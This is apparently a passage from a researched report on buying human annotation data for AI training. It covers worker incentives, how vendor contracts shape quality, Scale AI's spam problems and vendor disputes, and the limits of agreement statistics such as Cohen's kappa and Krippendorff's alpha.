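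In further experiments, the researchers varied the terms of the proofreading bonus. Setting the threshold at 25% of the mistakes that other workers found worked about as well as setting it at 75%. A threshold of 100% did not clearly improve on having no bonus, perhaps because some workers gave up. Another group had to find at least five mistakes, which is the same target as 25% of 20. These workers knew exactly how many they needed, and they found 1.9 fewer mistakes than those given only the percentage. A five-cent bonus made little or no difference, but larger bonuses helped.

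*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial and social incentives and found little variation in quality. This may be because the bonuses were small. Ho and colleagues note that they were only three cents on a base of 30. Workers did best when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers, which rewards agreement and only indirectly rewards accuracy.

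A large bonus can also fail to help. Ho and colleagues tested a one-dollar bonus on four tasks. It clearly helped only on the tasks where people who took longer also did better.

| Task | Workers | Gain associated with each extra minute | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 1,000 | 0.42 more mistakes found | Better work |
| Comparing pairs of images | 800 invited | 0.17 more pairs correct | Better work |
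| Copying out handwriting | 220 | None detected | No clear effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | None detected | No clear effect |

Workers with no bonus already got 95.2% of the words right on the handwriting task, which left little room for improvement. On the speech task they got only 75.4% right, but bonuses didn't improve accuracy, apparently because workers couldn't make out the remaining words however hard they tried.

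Ho and colleagues recommend that requesters run a small pilot at a fixed rate and check whether people who spend longer do better work. The pilot costs little, but it compares different people, so skilled workers who are both fast and accurate can hide the benefit of spending longer.

Unclear instructions can also prevent extra effort from improving the labels. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free for a wheelchair user or not. One group had detailed rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most two centimetres, and a handrail on any ramp. Another had the same rules without the handrail requirement or the two-centimetre limit. The third had only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help. Half of each group could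 also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were right.

Annotators given the full rules were 85.6% accurate, compared with 76.8% for those given the incomplete rules and 74.9% for those given the general standard. The bonus made much less difference. Accuracy was 80.1% among those who could earn it and 78.2% among those who couldn't. Annotators with both the full rules and the bonus did best, with an accuracy of 86.7% according to the paper's results and 87.5% according to its abstract.

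The bonus had a statistically significant effect only in the group with the full rules, which was also the group in which people who took longer were more accurate. Looking at a ramp for another three seconds helps someone who knows that it needs a handrail, but someone without that rule can still give the wrong answer however long they look.

Part of the advantage of the full rules came from the scoring, because the researchers had used those same rules to decide the correct labels. A person who thought that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail was wrong by definition. The 11-point gap is therefore not purely a difference in care or skill, though this matters less to a buyer that has its own definition and wants labels to match it.

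The bonus was also a fairly weak incentive. An annotator who gets 75% of labels right has about a 53% chance of passing the eight-out-of-ten test, and one who gets 80% right has about a 68% chance. Improving from 75% to 80% therefore raises the expected bonus by only about 46 pence. It is unclear how large £3 seemed to the participants, because the instructions gave their base pay as £4.50 an hour, while Laux and colleagues elsewhere describe £4.50 as the payment for the whole study. People who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each image, and an employer paying by the hour would have to pay for that time as well. The full rules added only 15% to the time people spent under the general standard, and the employer has to write them only once.

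### Whether pay crowds out motivation

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that buyers rely too heavily on money. In their account, contributors start with some interest in the work itself, but payment and control gradually erode it. The platform then has to pay more and supervise more closely to maintain quality, and contributors respond by looking for shortcuts. Santy and colleagues would prefer buyers to design work that people want to do and use payment sparingly.

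Santy and colleagues draw part of their evidence from a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Mark Lepper and his colleagues with preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. The experimenters promised some children a reward, surprised others with one and gave the rest nothing. Once the rewards had ended, the children who had expected one spent less of their free time drawing than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward were also rated slightly lower. Santy and colleagues suggest that the children may have looked back at their behaviour and concluded that they drew for the prize, or that the prize may have made drawing feel like an obligation. The paper also cites Wikipedia and Reddit, where unpaid contributors produce a great deal of good material.

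This experiment differs greatly from paid annotation. The main effect appeared after the rewards stopped, whereas annotators normally expect pay for as long as they work. The children also already liked drawing, whereas few people enjoy tasks such as labeling doorways. Laux and colleagues report that several meta-analyses consistently find that financial incentives improve performance on uninteresting work, but that the findings on interesting work conflict. Wikipedia's contributors choose subjects they know and care about, so the quality of their articles may owe as much to that choice as to the absence of pay.

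Evidence from work closer to annotation is mixed. The Planet Hunters volunteers had higher recall than any of the paid groups, and their precision fell less as the graphs got harder. But workers on the per-minute rate had higher precision overall. The volunteers were different people, some of them keen amateur astronomers, and used a somewhat different interface, so the comparison can't show how paying them would have affected their work.

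The Shenzhen internship offers a more direct test of whether piece rates crowd out motivation. Students who found the job meaningful typed more words and made fewer errors, and crowding out should have shrunk that advantage after the change in pay. Heywood and colleagues found no significant change, but with only 59 students, they could easily have missed a modest one.

An experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, which Ho and colleagues describe, supports the idea that payment can backfire. College students answered questions from IQ tests, and a very small payment for each correct answer made them do worse than no payment. A larger payment made them do better. This counts against the advice to use money sparingly, since the small payment lowered performance.

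### From ten-minute tasks to expert work

Ho and colleagues' tasks took 8.8 minutes on average, and labelling the 100 doorways took less than five minutes. Most participants did the task once and had no further dealings with the researchers. A lawyer who spends four hours writing a rubric and hopes to write another next week has more to lose by doing it badly, but also far more opportunities to cut corners.

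Pay may affect quality differently in even moderately longer jobs. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Gilchrist and colleagues that used a task of about three hours on oDesk, a marketplace for larger jobs. People who accepted $3 an hour and then learned they would get $4 did better work than people offered either rate from the start, perhaps out of gratitude. When Ho and colleagues tried a surprise payment in their image task, it worked no better than the same amount announced in advance. The platforms and tasks also differed, so job length may not explain the different results, but a vendor could not have predicted one result from the other.

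The effect of paying by time instead of by item is the most likely to carry over to expert work, at least in direction. An expert who isn't sure about a point can look it up, so extra time can help them fill gaps in their knowledge as well as catch slips. If it does, hurrying does more harm to a legal answer than to a label on a graph of a star's brightness. But a comparison between 21 and 35 seconds can't be used to estimate the size of the effect when a vendor cuts a target time from eight hours to five.

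Results on bonuses are harder to apply to expert work such as writing rubrics, because the researchers knew the right answers or could at least compare workers on a task that had right answers. A vendor that wants to reward good rubrics first has to decide what makes a rubric good, then pay another expert to judge it. Expert work is also more likely to be interesting, and studies disagree about how pay affects motivation for interesting work.

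In 2019 Hivemind compared managed teams with crowd workers. This kind of comparison is closer to how vendors organise their work, but it can't isolate the effect of pay, because a managed team can differ from a crowd in recruitment, training and supervision as well as pay. The results are also promoted by a vendor with an interest in the outcome.

An experiment on preference labels could adapt the method of Mao and colleagues, who used simulated planets. A researcher could plant a known error in one of two otherwise similar replies, such as the wrong deadline for returning a tenant's deposit, and randomly assign annotators to compare the replies for either a fixed sum per pair or an hourly wage. The rates would give both groups about the same income. The researcher could then use the annotators' choices to estimate how often each group noticed the error. The errors would have to vary in how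 hard they are to spot, because the piece-rate workers in the planet experiment fell furthest behind on the graphs where the planets were hardest to see.

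## The vendor's own incentives

In most of the experiments on pay, the researchers recruited the workers, set their pay and scored the results themselves. An AI developer that pays a vendor gives up much of that control, because the vendor decides whom to hire, how to pay them, how long to allow for each item and how much of their work to check.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a company that contracts directly with an annotator whose effort it can't observe. Using a vendor adds a second contract and a second party whose choices the company can't observe. Even if the company pays extra for careful work, the vendor can keep the money and tell its annotators to hurry.

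The vendor is better placed than the buyer to prevent careless work, because it has time records and reviewers and can follow each annotator for weeks. Buyers can rarely monitor the work this closely. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) found no direct channel between annotators and the people who ordered the data, though only two of its 12 interviewees thought such contact unnecessary. Whether the vendor uses its position to prevent careless work depends largely on how the buyer pays it.

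### Three ways to pay a vendor

In the order of 50,000 comparisons described earlier, the buyer paid $6 for each accepted comparison and annotators earned $30 an hour. The table shows what the vendor keeps from each comparison under that contract and two others, before review and other costs, when annotators take four, six or nine minutes.

| Buyer pays | Annotator earns | Vendor keeps at 4 minutes | At 6 minutes | At 9 minutes | Who usually pays for rework |
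|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 an item | $30 an hour | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.50 | Vendor |
| $6 an item | $3 an item | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | Annotator |
| Wages plus 50% | $30 an hour | $1.00 | $1.50 | $2.25 | Buyer |

If *p* is the price per item, *w* the hourly wage, *t* the hours an item takes and *f* the percentage fee, the vendor's margin in the first and last rows is

$$m_{\text{item}} = p - wt \qquad\qquad m_{\text{fee}} = fwt$$

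An extra minute of an annotator's time costs the vendor 50 cents under the first contract and earns it 25 cents under the other.

In the first row, the vendor gains from faster work but the annotators don't, so the vendor has to push them. Cutting the average time from six minutes to five would save the vendor $25,000 on the whole order. micro1, a vendor that advises buyers against this arrangement, warns that it leads vendors to demand the fastest possible work and to stretch the limits of the quality they agreed to deliver.

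Reviewing one comparison in twenty instead of one in five would save the vendor another $13,500. If one comparison in ten is wrong, a reviewer has to check ten on average to find an error, which costs $18, and redoing the comparison costs $3 more. If the buyer finds the error and sends back only that comparison, the vendor pays just the $3. Review becomes worthwhile for the vendor when a few errors can lead the buyer to return a whole batch, or when one check exposes a careless annotator who would otherwise do another thousand comparisons.

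When the client pays the vendor per item and the vendor pays annotators per item, both the vendor and the annotators earn more per hour if the annotators work faster. The vendor keeps $3 per comparison, so an annotator who finishes 15 comparisons an hour brings in $45, and one who finishes ten brings in $30. Scale AI built much of its business this way. Sacra's *Scale Must Cannibalize Its Labeling Business*, an investor research report, describes usage-based charges and gross margins above 50%, and Sacra's *From Scale to Specialist Infrastructure* adds that Scale paid contractors per task through its platform Remotasks.

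A vendor that pays per item can also refuse to pay for work it rejects, which moves the cost of errors to the annotator. Inc. (2024) reported that contractors for Outlier, a Scale subsidiary, complained of non-payment, but the complaints don't establish whether Scale had rejected the work or simply failed to pay for it. A vendor on these terms wants its own reviewers, not the buyer, to find annotators' errors.

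Under the percentage fee, the buyer pays for rework, and the vendor collects its fee on those hours too. The vendor can therefore afford to look for errors and report them, but it earns nothing extra by preventing them. It also earns more when annotators work slowly or have higher hourly rates. If it persuades the buyer that the comparisons need lawyers at $60 an hour instead of law graduates at $30, its fee for a six-minute comparison doubles from $1.50 to $3, whether or not the lawyers choose better.

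With a fixed fee per hour, the vendor would no longer earn more by recommending expensive people, but it would still earn more from long hours. A fixed fee for managing the whole project would remove both incentives, but would leave the vendor with little to gain from doing the job well.

### The sellers' case for hourly billing

Mercor and micro1 both charge a percentage on top of annotators' hourly pay, and both recommend this kind of contract to buyers. Mercor argues that annotators paid per item rush and pick the easiest tasks, which leaves the buyer with too few hard examples. It also argues that a vendor paid a fixed price has reason to hide how it produces the data, since it profits from cheap labour and minimal review.

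Mercor's argument about changing instructions is harder to attribute to self-interest. Agreeing a price per item can take weeks, because the vendor has to estimate how long the work will take and how many people will review it. Mercor expects the instructions to change within a month, and then the two sides have to agree a new price. An hourly contract lets a research team change the task the same day without renegotiating the price. It also avoids the problem Dzieza's interviewees described, in which the task grew but the time allowed for it did not.

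Mercor says that saving 10% on each written answer is trivial next to the cost of retraining a model because the data was bad. That is true if per-item contracts produce data bad enough to force retraining and hourly contracts don't, but Mercor supports this with reasoning, not measurements. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020), which is not a vendor's guide, says more cautiously that paying per transaction may encourage speed, while a flat rate combined with quality metrics may encourage better annotations. Hourly billing without those metrics follows only part of this advice.

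A vendor that charges a flat percentage fee earns more with every hour it bills, while the buyer wants fewer hours. Even so, micro1 says such a fee can align everyone's incentives. Mercor concedes that hourly annotators may be inefficient and that vendors may recommend people who are over-qualified or overpaid. Its remedies include monitoring how long each annotator takes and hiring experts who enjoy the work, because it expects them to be less likely to cheat for a little more money.

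That monitoring may help explain why Mercor's annotators complained of shrinking target times, even though a company that charges a percentage fee should earn more when they work slowly. A buyer that pays by the hour can still compare vendors on cost per finished rubric, which gives each vendor a reason to speed people up. Mercor lists a maximum paid time per task as one way to control costs, but notes that this limit discourages annotators from taking on complex work.

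Buyers may not have moved to hourly billing as widely as the sellers' advice suggests. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, describes buyers typically paying vendors by the task or project, and vendors paying the experts. The vendor bases its quote on what the experts usually earn and how long they will need, so it loses money if its estimate is too low. micro1's advice to ask how the annotators are paid is useful under any of these contracts, including micro1's own.

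### Scale AI's work for Google

From March 2023 to April 2024, Scale ran a programme called Bulba Experts to produce training data for Google's chatbot. Sam Blum, a reporter at Inc., obtained internal documents about it and published them as *Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google* (2025). Landymore writes in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that the programme was supposed to employ experts in the relevant fields, and that the work often required advanced degrees.

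Many contributors had no such degree. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that nobody checked backgrounds or qualifications. The documents contain complaints about spam, defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The team that assigned contributors once sent the queue manager's group 800 spammers, who filled all of its tasks with junk.

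Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway. Some whom Scale caught came back using a VPN, software that disguises a user's location. The queue manager blamed volume, saying people could submit "garbage" because there weren't enough reviewers to track them down. Scale told supervisors to run entries through a detector of AI-written text. Supervisors also received instructions in memos to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Excluding a country is quick, but it removes careful annotators along with the spammers and does nothing about unqualified people elsewhere.

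Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before delivery. Osborne's account and the contractors' could both be true if Scale paid for a great deal of junk and then threw most of it away. The company would then have borne the cost and had a strong reason to stop the spam.

Other leaked files support the claim that Scale was at least trying to police the quality of its contractors' work. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* covers Business Insider's discovery that Scale had left thousands of pages of project material in public Google documents, including spreadsheets that sorted contractors into "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating".

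The quality of Google's data depends on how much spam the safeguards missed. Suppose contributors submitted 100,000 answers and 20,000 were spam. If Scale caught 90% of the spam and discarded nothing else, 2,000 of the 82,000 answers it delivered would be spam, or 2.4%. If it caught 60%, the share would be 9.1%, and Scale could still truthfully say that it had safeguards.

Internal complaints about spam establish that junk entered Scale's system and that staff knew about it, but not what Google received. To determine that, one would have to trace known spammers' work into the delivered batches, then find out which batches Google rejected and which it used for training. In the passage that ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes, the Inc. article only "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers muddied Google's data.

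The person doing the annotation may not be the one the vendor hired. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which people with European accounts on Scale's Outlier platform rent them to workers elsewhere and split the pay. The vendor then depends on a third party whose effort is hidden, and checking the account holder's degree would not reveal the arrangement.

### Meta's researchers and Scale's data

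Meta had been buying data from Scale since 2019 when it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in June 2025. That August, Zeff and Temkin (2025) reported in *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* that Meta's core research group, TBD Labs, was also using Scale's rivals Surge and Mercor. Several of their sources said that researchers there considered Scale's data low quality and preferred the other two. A Meta spokesperson disputed that there were quality problems, and Scale pointed to its earlier announcement that Meta was expanding their commercial relationship.

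The anonymous sources gave opinions, without error rates or test results. Meta's denial is no better supported, and Meta had just spent billions of dollars on the company it was defending. Using several vendors is also normal, and Meta had worked with Surge and Mercor before TBD Labs existed. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (2025), a later critical blog post, states that Meta discovered Scale's work fell short of promised standards, which goes further than Zeff and Temkin reported.

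If the researchers were right, carelessness may not have been the cause. An annotator with no tax expertise can follow every instruction and still write a poor answer about tax law. Scale had built its business on a large, cheap workforce for simple tasks, whereas Surge and Mercor paid more and recruited specialists from the start.

*Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) reports that the heads of Surge, Mercor and Handshake all claim Scale had quality problems before Meta invested. All three companies would gain from Scale's lost customers. Edwin Chen, who founded Surge after receiving badly labelled data in earlier jobs at Google, Twitter and Facebook, calls most of his competitors "body shops" that substitute quantity for quality.

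### Whether the fear of losing a customer is enough

A vendor that expects more orders has something to lose by delivering bad work. In the example, hurrying annotators and cutting review saves a vendor on a per-item contract $38,500. If *S* is that saving and *V* is the margin on the future orders it could lose, cutting corners pays when

$$S > (q_{\text{cut}} - q_{\text{careful}})\,V$$

where the two *q*s are the chances of losing the buyer after careless and careful work. The original order left the vendor $132,000 after wages and review. If it hopes for five more like it, carelessness has to raise the chance of losing the buyer by only about six percentage points before it stops paying. If it expects just one more order, the figure is 29 points.

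The threat of losing a buyer gives a vendor a reason to improve its data only to the extent that careless work makes the loss more likely. A buyer that can't judge quality, or that leaves over price or ownership, is about as likely to abandon a careful vendor as a careless one. Its vendors may be very afraid of losing its business and still have no reason to improve the data.

Vendors have reason to fear losing customers. Dzieza and Field cite rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that put AI developers' 2025 spending on data at more than $10 billion, most of it from about five companies. The developers all use several suppliers and switch quickly between them. Appen, an older vendor, once got 80% of its revenue from five clients, and its market value has fallen by 97% since August 2020 as training methods changed and customers left.

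Scale's loss of business had little to do with measured quality, as far as outsiders can tell. Google and OpenAI pulled back after Meta invested in Scale, when rival laboratories no longer trusted it to be neutral. OpenAI said it had already been looking elsewhere for more specialised data, according to Fortune. By September 2025, Scale's interim chief executive said Scale was still working with both companies, as well as Microsoft and xAI.

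Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) puts Scale's 2025 revenue at just under $1 billion, up from $870 million. That figure includes software for large companies and governments, so we can't tell from it how much the laboratories were buying. Meta had agreed to spend at least $500 million a year on Scale's data for five years, according to a source quoted in Goldman and Garfinkle's *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet* (2025). Such a commitment weakens a customer's threat to leave, although the customer can still complain.

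Annotators can be worse off when a vendor loses business. Contractors interviewed for Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* described lower pay, long unpaid training sessions and less work at Scale after the Meta deal, and said people were leaving the platform. If the most skilled leave first, losing customers could make the next batch of data worse. Parts of the laboratory business were still shrinking in December 2026, when Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves customers such as OpenAI and Google. Osborne said the company was restructuring the team to serve its customers better and was still investing in that business (Faisal, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, 2026).

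Rapid growth weakens the threat further. Demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight after the Meta deal, more than it could meet, so a vendor that disappointed one buyer then might have found another within days. Huxiu adds that buyers rarely want the same material twice. A vendor that has covered one branch of law must move to another, probably with different lawyers, so the quality of its first order is a poor guide to the quality of its second.

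Vendors also compete on what buyers can see, such as annotators' credentials. Surge advertises Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and Mercor advertises former Goldman Sachs analysts, but a buyer can't easily tell how many of its own items such people worked on. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* summarises an investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that Scale had recruited thousands of highly qualified people and left them idle for months while workers on minimal pay did the annotation. The post calls this window dressing for investors. Shifting demand could also explain the idle recruits, but in either case their qualifications didn't improve the data.

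### Buyers who compare results

Some buyers get around these problems by judging vendors on the models their data produces. Meta was doing this by 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) reported that different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to "markedly different downstream model performance", and advised checking data even when it comes from a vendor. Meta got better results when it set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and used a much smaller set written through its own vendors, which it stopped collecting at 27,540 examples.

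The paper doesn't name the vendors or give the size of the differences. Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues ran a small public version of the same test in *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024). They gave two vendors the same 2,000 product reviews and asked for every use of the product that the reviewer mentioned favourably, such as reading or keeping in touch while travelling. They then trained identical models on each vendor's labels and tested them on another 2,000 reviews. The model trained on Vendor A's labels did significantly better than the one trained on Vendor B's, and both did worse than models trained on the researchers' own labels or GPT-4's.

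The researchers wrote the guidelines and labelled the test set, which gave their own labels an advantage but doesn't explain the gap between the vendors. Kohlenberg and colleagues chose both vendors based on past experience and other customers' reviews, so choosing by reputation was not enough to ensure equally good work.

A vendor's promise of internal review is also a poor guide to label quality. *Quality Assured* (2024) compared four annotation companies with Amazon Mechanical Turk on outlining objects in images, using 57,648 annotated images. The companies did better than Mechanical Turk, but their own quality checks improved the outlines only marginally, if at all, so a buyer that pays extra for internal review may get very little benefit.

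According to Huxiu, Chinese AI developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and to run ablations, in which they train a model with and without a dataset and compare the results. They blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be messy. This gives vendors a reason to care about errors that no reviewer would have caught. But ablations are expensive, and a weak result may mean that the buyer ordered the wrong kind of data. Even the product-review comparison needed a 2,000-item answer key. At the researchers' pace of about 100 reviews an hour, labelling it once would take 20 hours, even though the reviews were short and covered products like e-readers.

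## What makes a label good: accuracy, agreement and legitimate disagreement

Few buyers have an answer key like the one in the product-review comparison. A common substitute is inter-annotator agreement, how often different annotators give the same item the same label. Buyers can calculate it without knowing the right answers, but for the same reason it is a limited measure of quality.

### Four meanings of quality

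People who call a label good may mean that it matches a true answer, that it follows the written instructions, that other annotators chose it too, or that it helps the model. The same label often meets all four standards, but not for the question of when Malaysia became independent, which *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

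Suppose an annotator can accept 1957, 1963 or both. "Both" is the most accurate label, because each date answers a reasonable reading of the question. If the buyer's instructions say to accept only the year the country took its present name, only 1963 follows them. If the other annotators all grew up on the peninsula and chose 1957, the annotator must also choose 1957 to agree with them. The chatbot might learn more from a written reply explaining the two dates than from any of these labels.

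Which meaning of "good" matters most depends on how the buyer will use the label. An answer key for a test needs accuracy. For a category the buyer has defined, such as a barrier-free entrance, following the instructions matters more. The buyer is ultimately paying for usefulness to the model, but that is hard to judge one label at a time. An accurate label may change nothing if the model already handles that kind of item well.

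### Correcting agreement for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two annotators gave the same label, out of all the items they both labelled. In an example from Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree that 20 are statements and 50 are requests, so their percentage agreement is 70%.

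Some of that agreement could be luck. One of them called 30% of the utterances statements and the other 40%. If they had picked labels at those rates without listening to a word, they would still have agreed on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54% of the utterances. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *A*<sub>o</sub>, with this expected agreement, *A*<sub>e</sub>:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35$$

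A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two annotators agreed on 70% of labels, when chance alone would have produced 54%. They therefore achieved 16 of the possible 46 percentage points above chance, a kappa of about 0.35.

Suppose two hurried annotators label comments as safe or unsafe, and each marks 95% of them "safe" regardless of what the comments say. Both choose "safe" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the comments and "unsafe" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree 90.5% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 90.5%, so kappa is zero.

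If 95% of the comments really are safe, each of these annotators is also right 90.5% of the time but finds only one in twenty of the unsafe comments. Overall accuracy can therefore be as misleading as percentage agreement when one answer is much more common than the other.

### Low kappa from rare categories

Careful annotators can also get a low kappa. Suppose two people read every comment, and each correctly labels 95% of the safe comments and 95% of the unsafe ones, with independent mistakes. They agree on 90.5% of the comments regardless of what share is unsafe, but their kappa depends heavily on that share.

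| Annotators | Comments that are unsafe | Kappa | Unsafe comments each one finds | "Unsafe" labels the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 0.81 | 95% | 91% |
| Careful | 5% | 0.45 | 95% | 50% |
| Careful | 1% | 0.14 | 95% | 19% |
| Hurried | 5% | 0 | 5% | 5% |

The careful annotators are equally skilled in all three rows. Kappa falls because chance agreement rises when nearly every comment is safe, so a low kappa does not prove that anyone was careless. But it does point to a problem with the labels. When 1% of comments are unsafe, a careful annotator marks 5.9% of all comments "unsafe", and about five in six of those are false alarms. Artstein and Poesio defend kappa on similar grounds, arguing that when one category dominates, reliability should be judged by whether people can agree on the rare one.

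Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue that kappa can be misleadingly low when one category is very common. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. They agreed 84.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.04. Zec and colleagues recommend another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement in such cases. It was 0.88 for the same classifications.

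Their complaint has some merit. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that annotators may put most cases in one category because most cases belong there, and kappa does not credit them for recognising this. But the two hurried annotators would score about 0.90 on AC1, although neither paid any attention to the comments. In the clinical trials, one evaluator found no community trials, while the others found four and six, and a score of 0.88 does not show this difference. A buyer looking for rare harmful content would learn more from the last column of the table, which separates the careful pair from the hurried one without correcting for chance.

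### More annotators and near misses

Cohen's kappa is designed for two annotators, and in its basic form it treats every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, allows for missing labels and can count a near miss as less serious than a wide one. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>, where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two people, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four, so *D*<sub>o</sub> is 0.4. They used 14 zeros and 6 ones in total, so the probability that two labels drawn from the pool differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.442.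 Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.10, because their 60% agreement is only slightly higher than the 56% expected by chance.

Alpha can change a great deal depending on whether small disagreements count as much as large ones. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) describes five people who judged from 40 newspaper articles how well a political challenger was doing, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when small differences counted for less than large ones and 0.48 when all differences counted equally. A vendor that reports an alpha for ratings of helpfulness from one to five should say which version it used.

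Researchers often treat an agreement score of 0.8 as good and 0.67 as barely tolerable. These thresholds come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as news articles, and Krippendorff himself later called 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio say that choosing an adequate level is "little more than a black art".

### Perfect agreement on wrong answers

Suppose two annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies, and both always choose the longer one. The longer reply appears first in half the pairs, so each annotator chooses "first" and "second" equally often. Chance agreement is 50%, but they agree on every pair:

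$$\kappa = \frac{1 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 1$$

Alpha is also 1 when both annotators always choose the longer reply. If the longer reply is better in 60% of the pairs, both are wrong about the other 40%.

Two careful annotators who each label 85% of the items correctly, and make their mistakes independently, would agree on 74.5% of the items and have a kappa of 0.49. A buyer that used kappa to choose between the two pairs of annotators would keep the wrong pair.

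The usual argument from agreement to quality runs roughly as follows:

1. The annotators agree far more often than they would by chance.
2. They worked independently, so they did not get their answers from each other or from a common source.
3. The only feature of the items that could lead them to the same labels is the one the buyer asked about.
4. The labels therefore reflect that feature.

Kappa and alpha provide evidence only for the first premise. Copying violates the second, so Hayes and Krippendorff require people to work separately before anyone calculates a coefficient. Annotators can also copy from the same outside source. Several of Google's raters, with three minutes each to check a drug dose, could have taken the same wrong figure from the first page returned by a web search. Annotators who consult the same chatbot can likewise repeat its mistakes. Artstein and Poesio also count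 discussing hard cases as a breach of independence. Discussion may well improve the final label, but agreement reached after it is no longer evidence of reliability.

When annotators share a shortcut, the third premise fails instead. The two who choose longer replies give the same answer because both judge by length, even though neither copied the other and they may never have met.

Tight target times make annotators more likely to choose the longer reply without checking it. An annotator can see immediately which reply is longer, but needs several minutes to find out how long a landlord has to return a deposit. If a vendor cuts the target time and more annotators rely on length, agreement could rise as accuracy falls. Rewarding annotators for agreeing with their colleagues would make this worse by penalising anyone who took the time to discover that the shorter reply was right. A buyer can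 check for the problem by including pairs in which the longer reply contains a known error, because agreement on the shorter reply in those pairs is much better evidence of careful reading.

### Errors the model can learn

How useful labels are to a model also depends on whether their errors form a pattern. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated 3,000 items with known true labels in five categories. They created 200 flawed versions of the labels, with kappas from 0 to 1, then trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest.

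When the simulated annotators made random mistakes, the mistakes had little effect on what the network learned, even when kappa was low. The network scored higher against the true labels than against the flawed ones, because it sometimes gave the right answer where the annotator had not. When the annotators overused one category, the network learned to overuse it too, and testing it against labels with the same bias overstated its accuracy. Where the features only weakly predicted the right label, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

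The simulation was far simpler than a chatbot, because its network had only one feature to learn from. But the mechanism does not depend on that simplicity, since a learning system is built to find patterns, whether or not the buyer wanted them. Reidsma and Carletta advise researchers to focus less on the amount of disagreement and more on its form. One of their checks looks only at the items on which two annotators disagree and tests whether one person's labels help predict the other's. If they do, the errors contain a pattern that a model could learn.

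### Disagreement that isn't error

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. The data can be ambiguous. For example, the comment "people like you should stay off the roads" could be a threat or a complaint about somebody's driving, and an annotator can't tell which without the rest of the conversation.

Missing instructions cause disagreement too. Two careful people may label the same insult differently because nobody has told them whether harassment includes a single rude remark. The buyer can fix this by writing the rule. The design of the task can also affect labels in ways that are harder to notice. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes hate speech experiments in which labels changed significantly depending on whether the classification questions appeared on one screen or two. Annotators also became slightly less likely to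 call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

Labels also vary with annotators' backgrounds. Beck (2023), in *Quality aspects of annotated data*, reviews a study in which conservative annotators labelled African American English as toxic more often, but racist language as toxic less often. In another, people whose first language was not English marked fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did. It is hard to tell whether this second difference is an error, because some annotators may have missed slang or sarcasm, while others may have understood the tweet and judged it less harshly.

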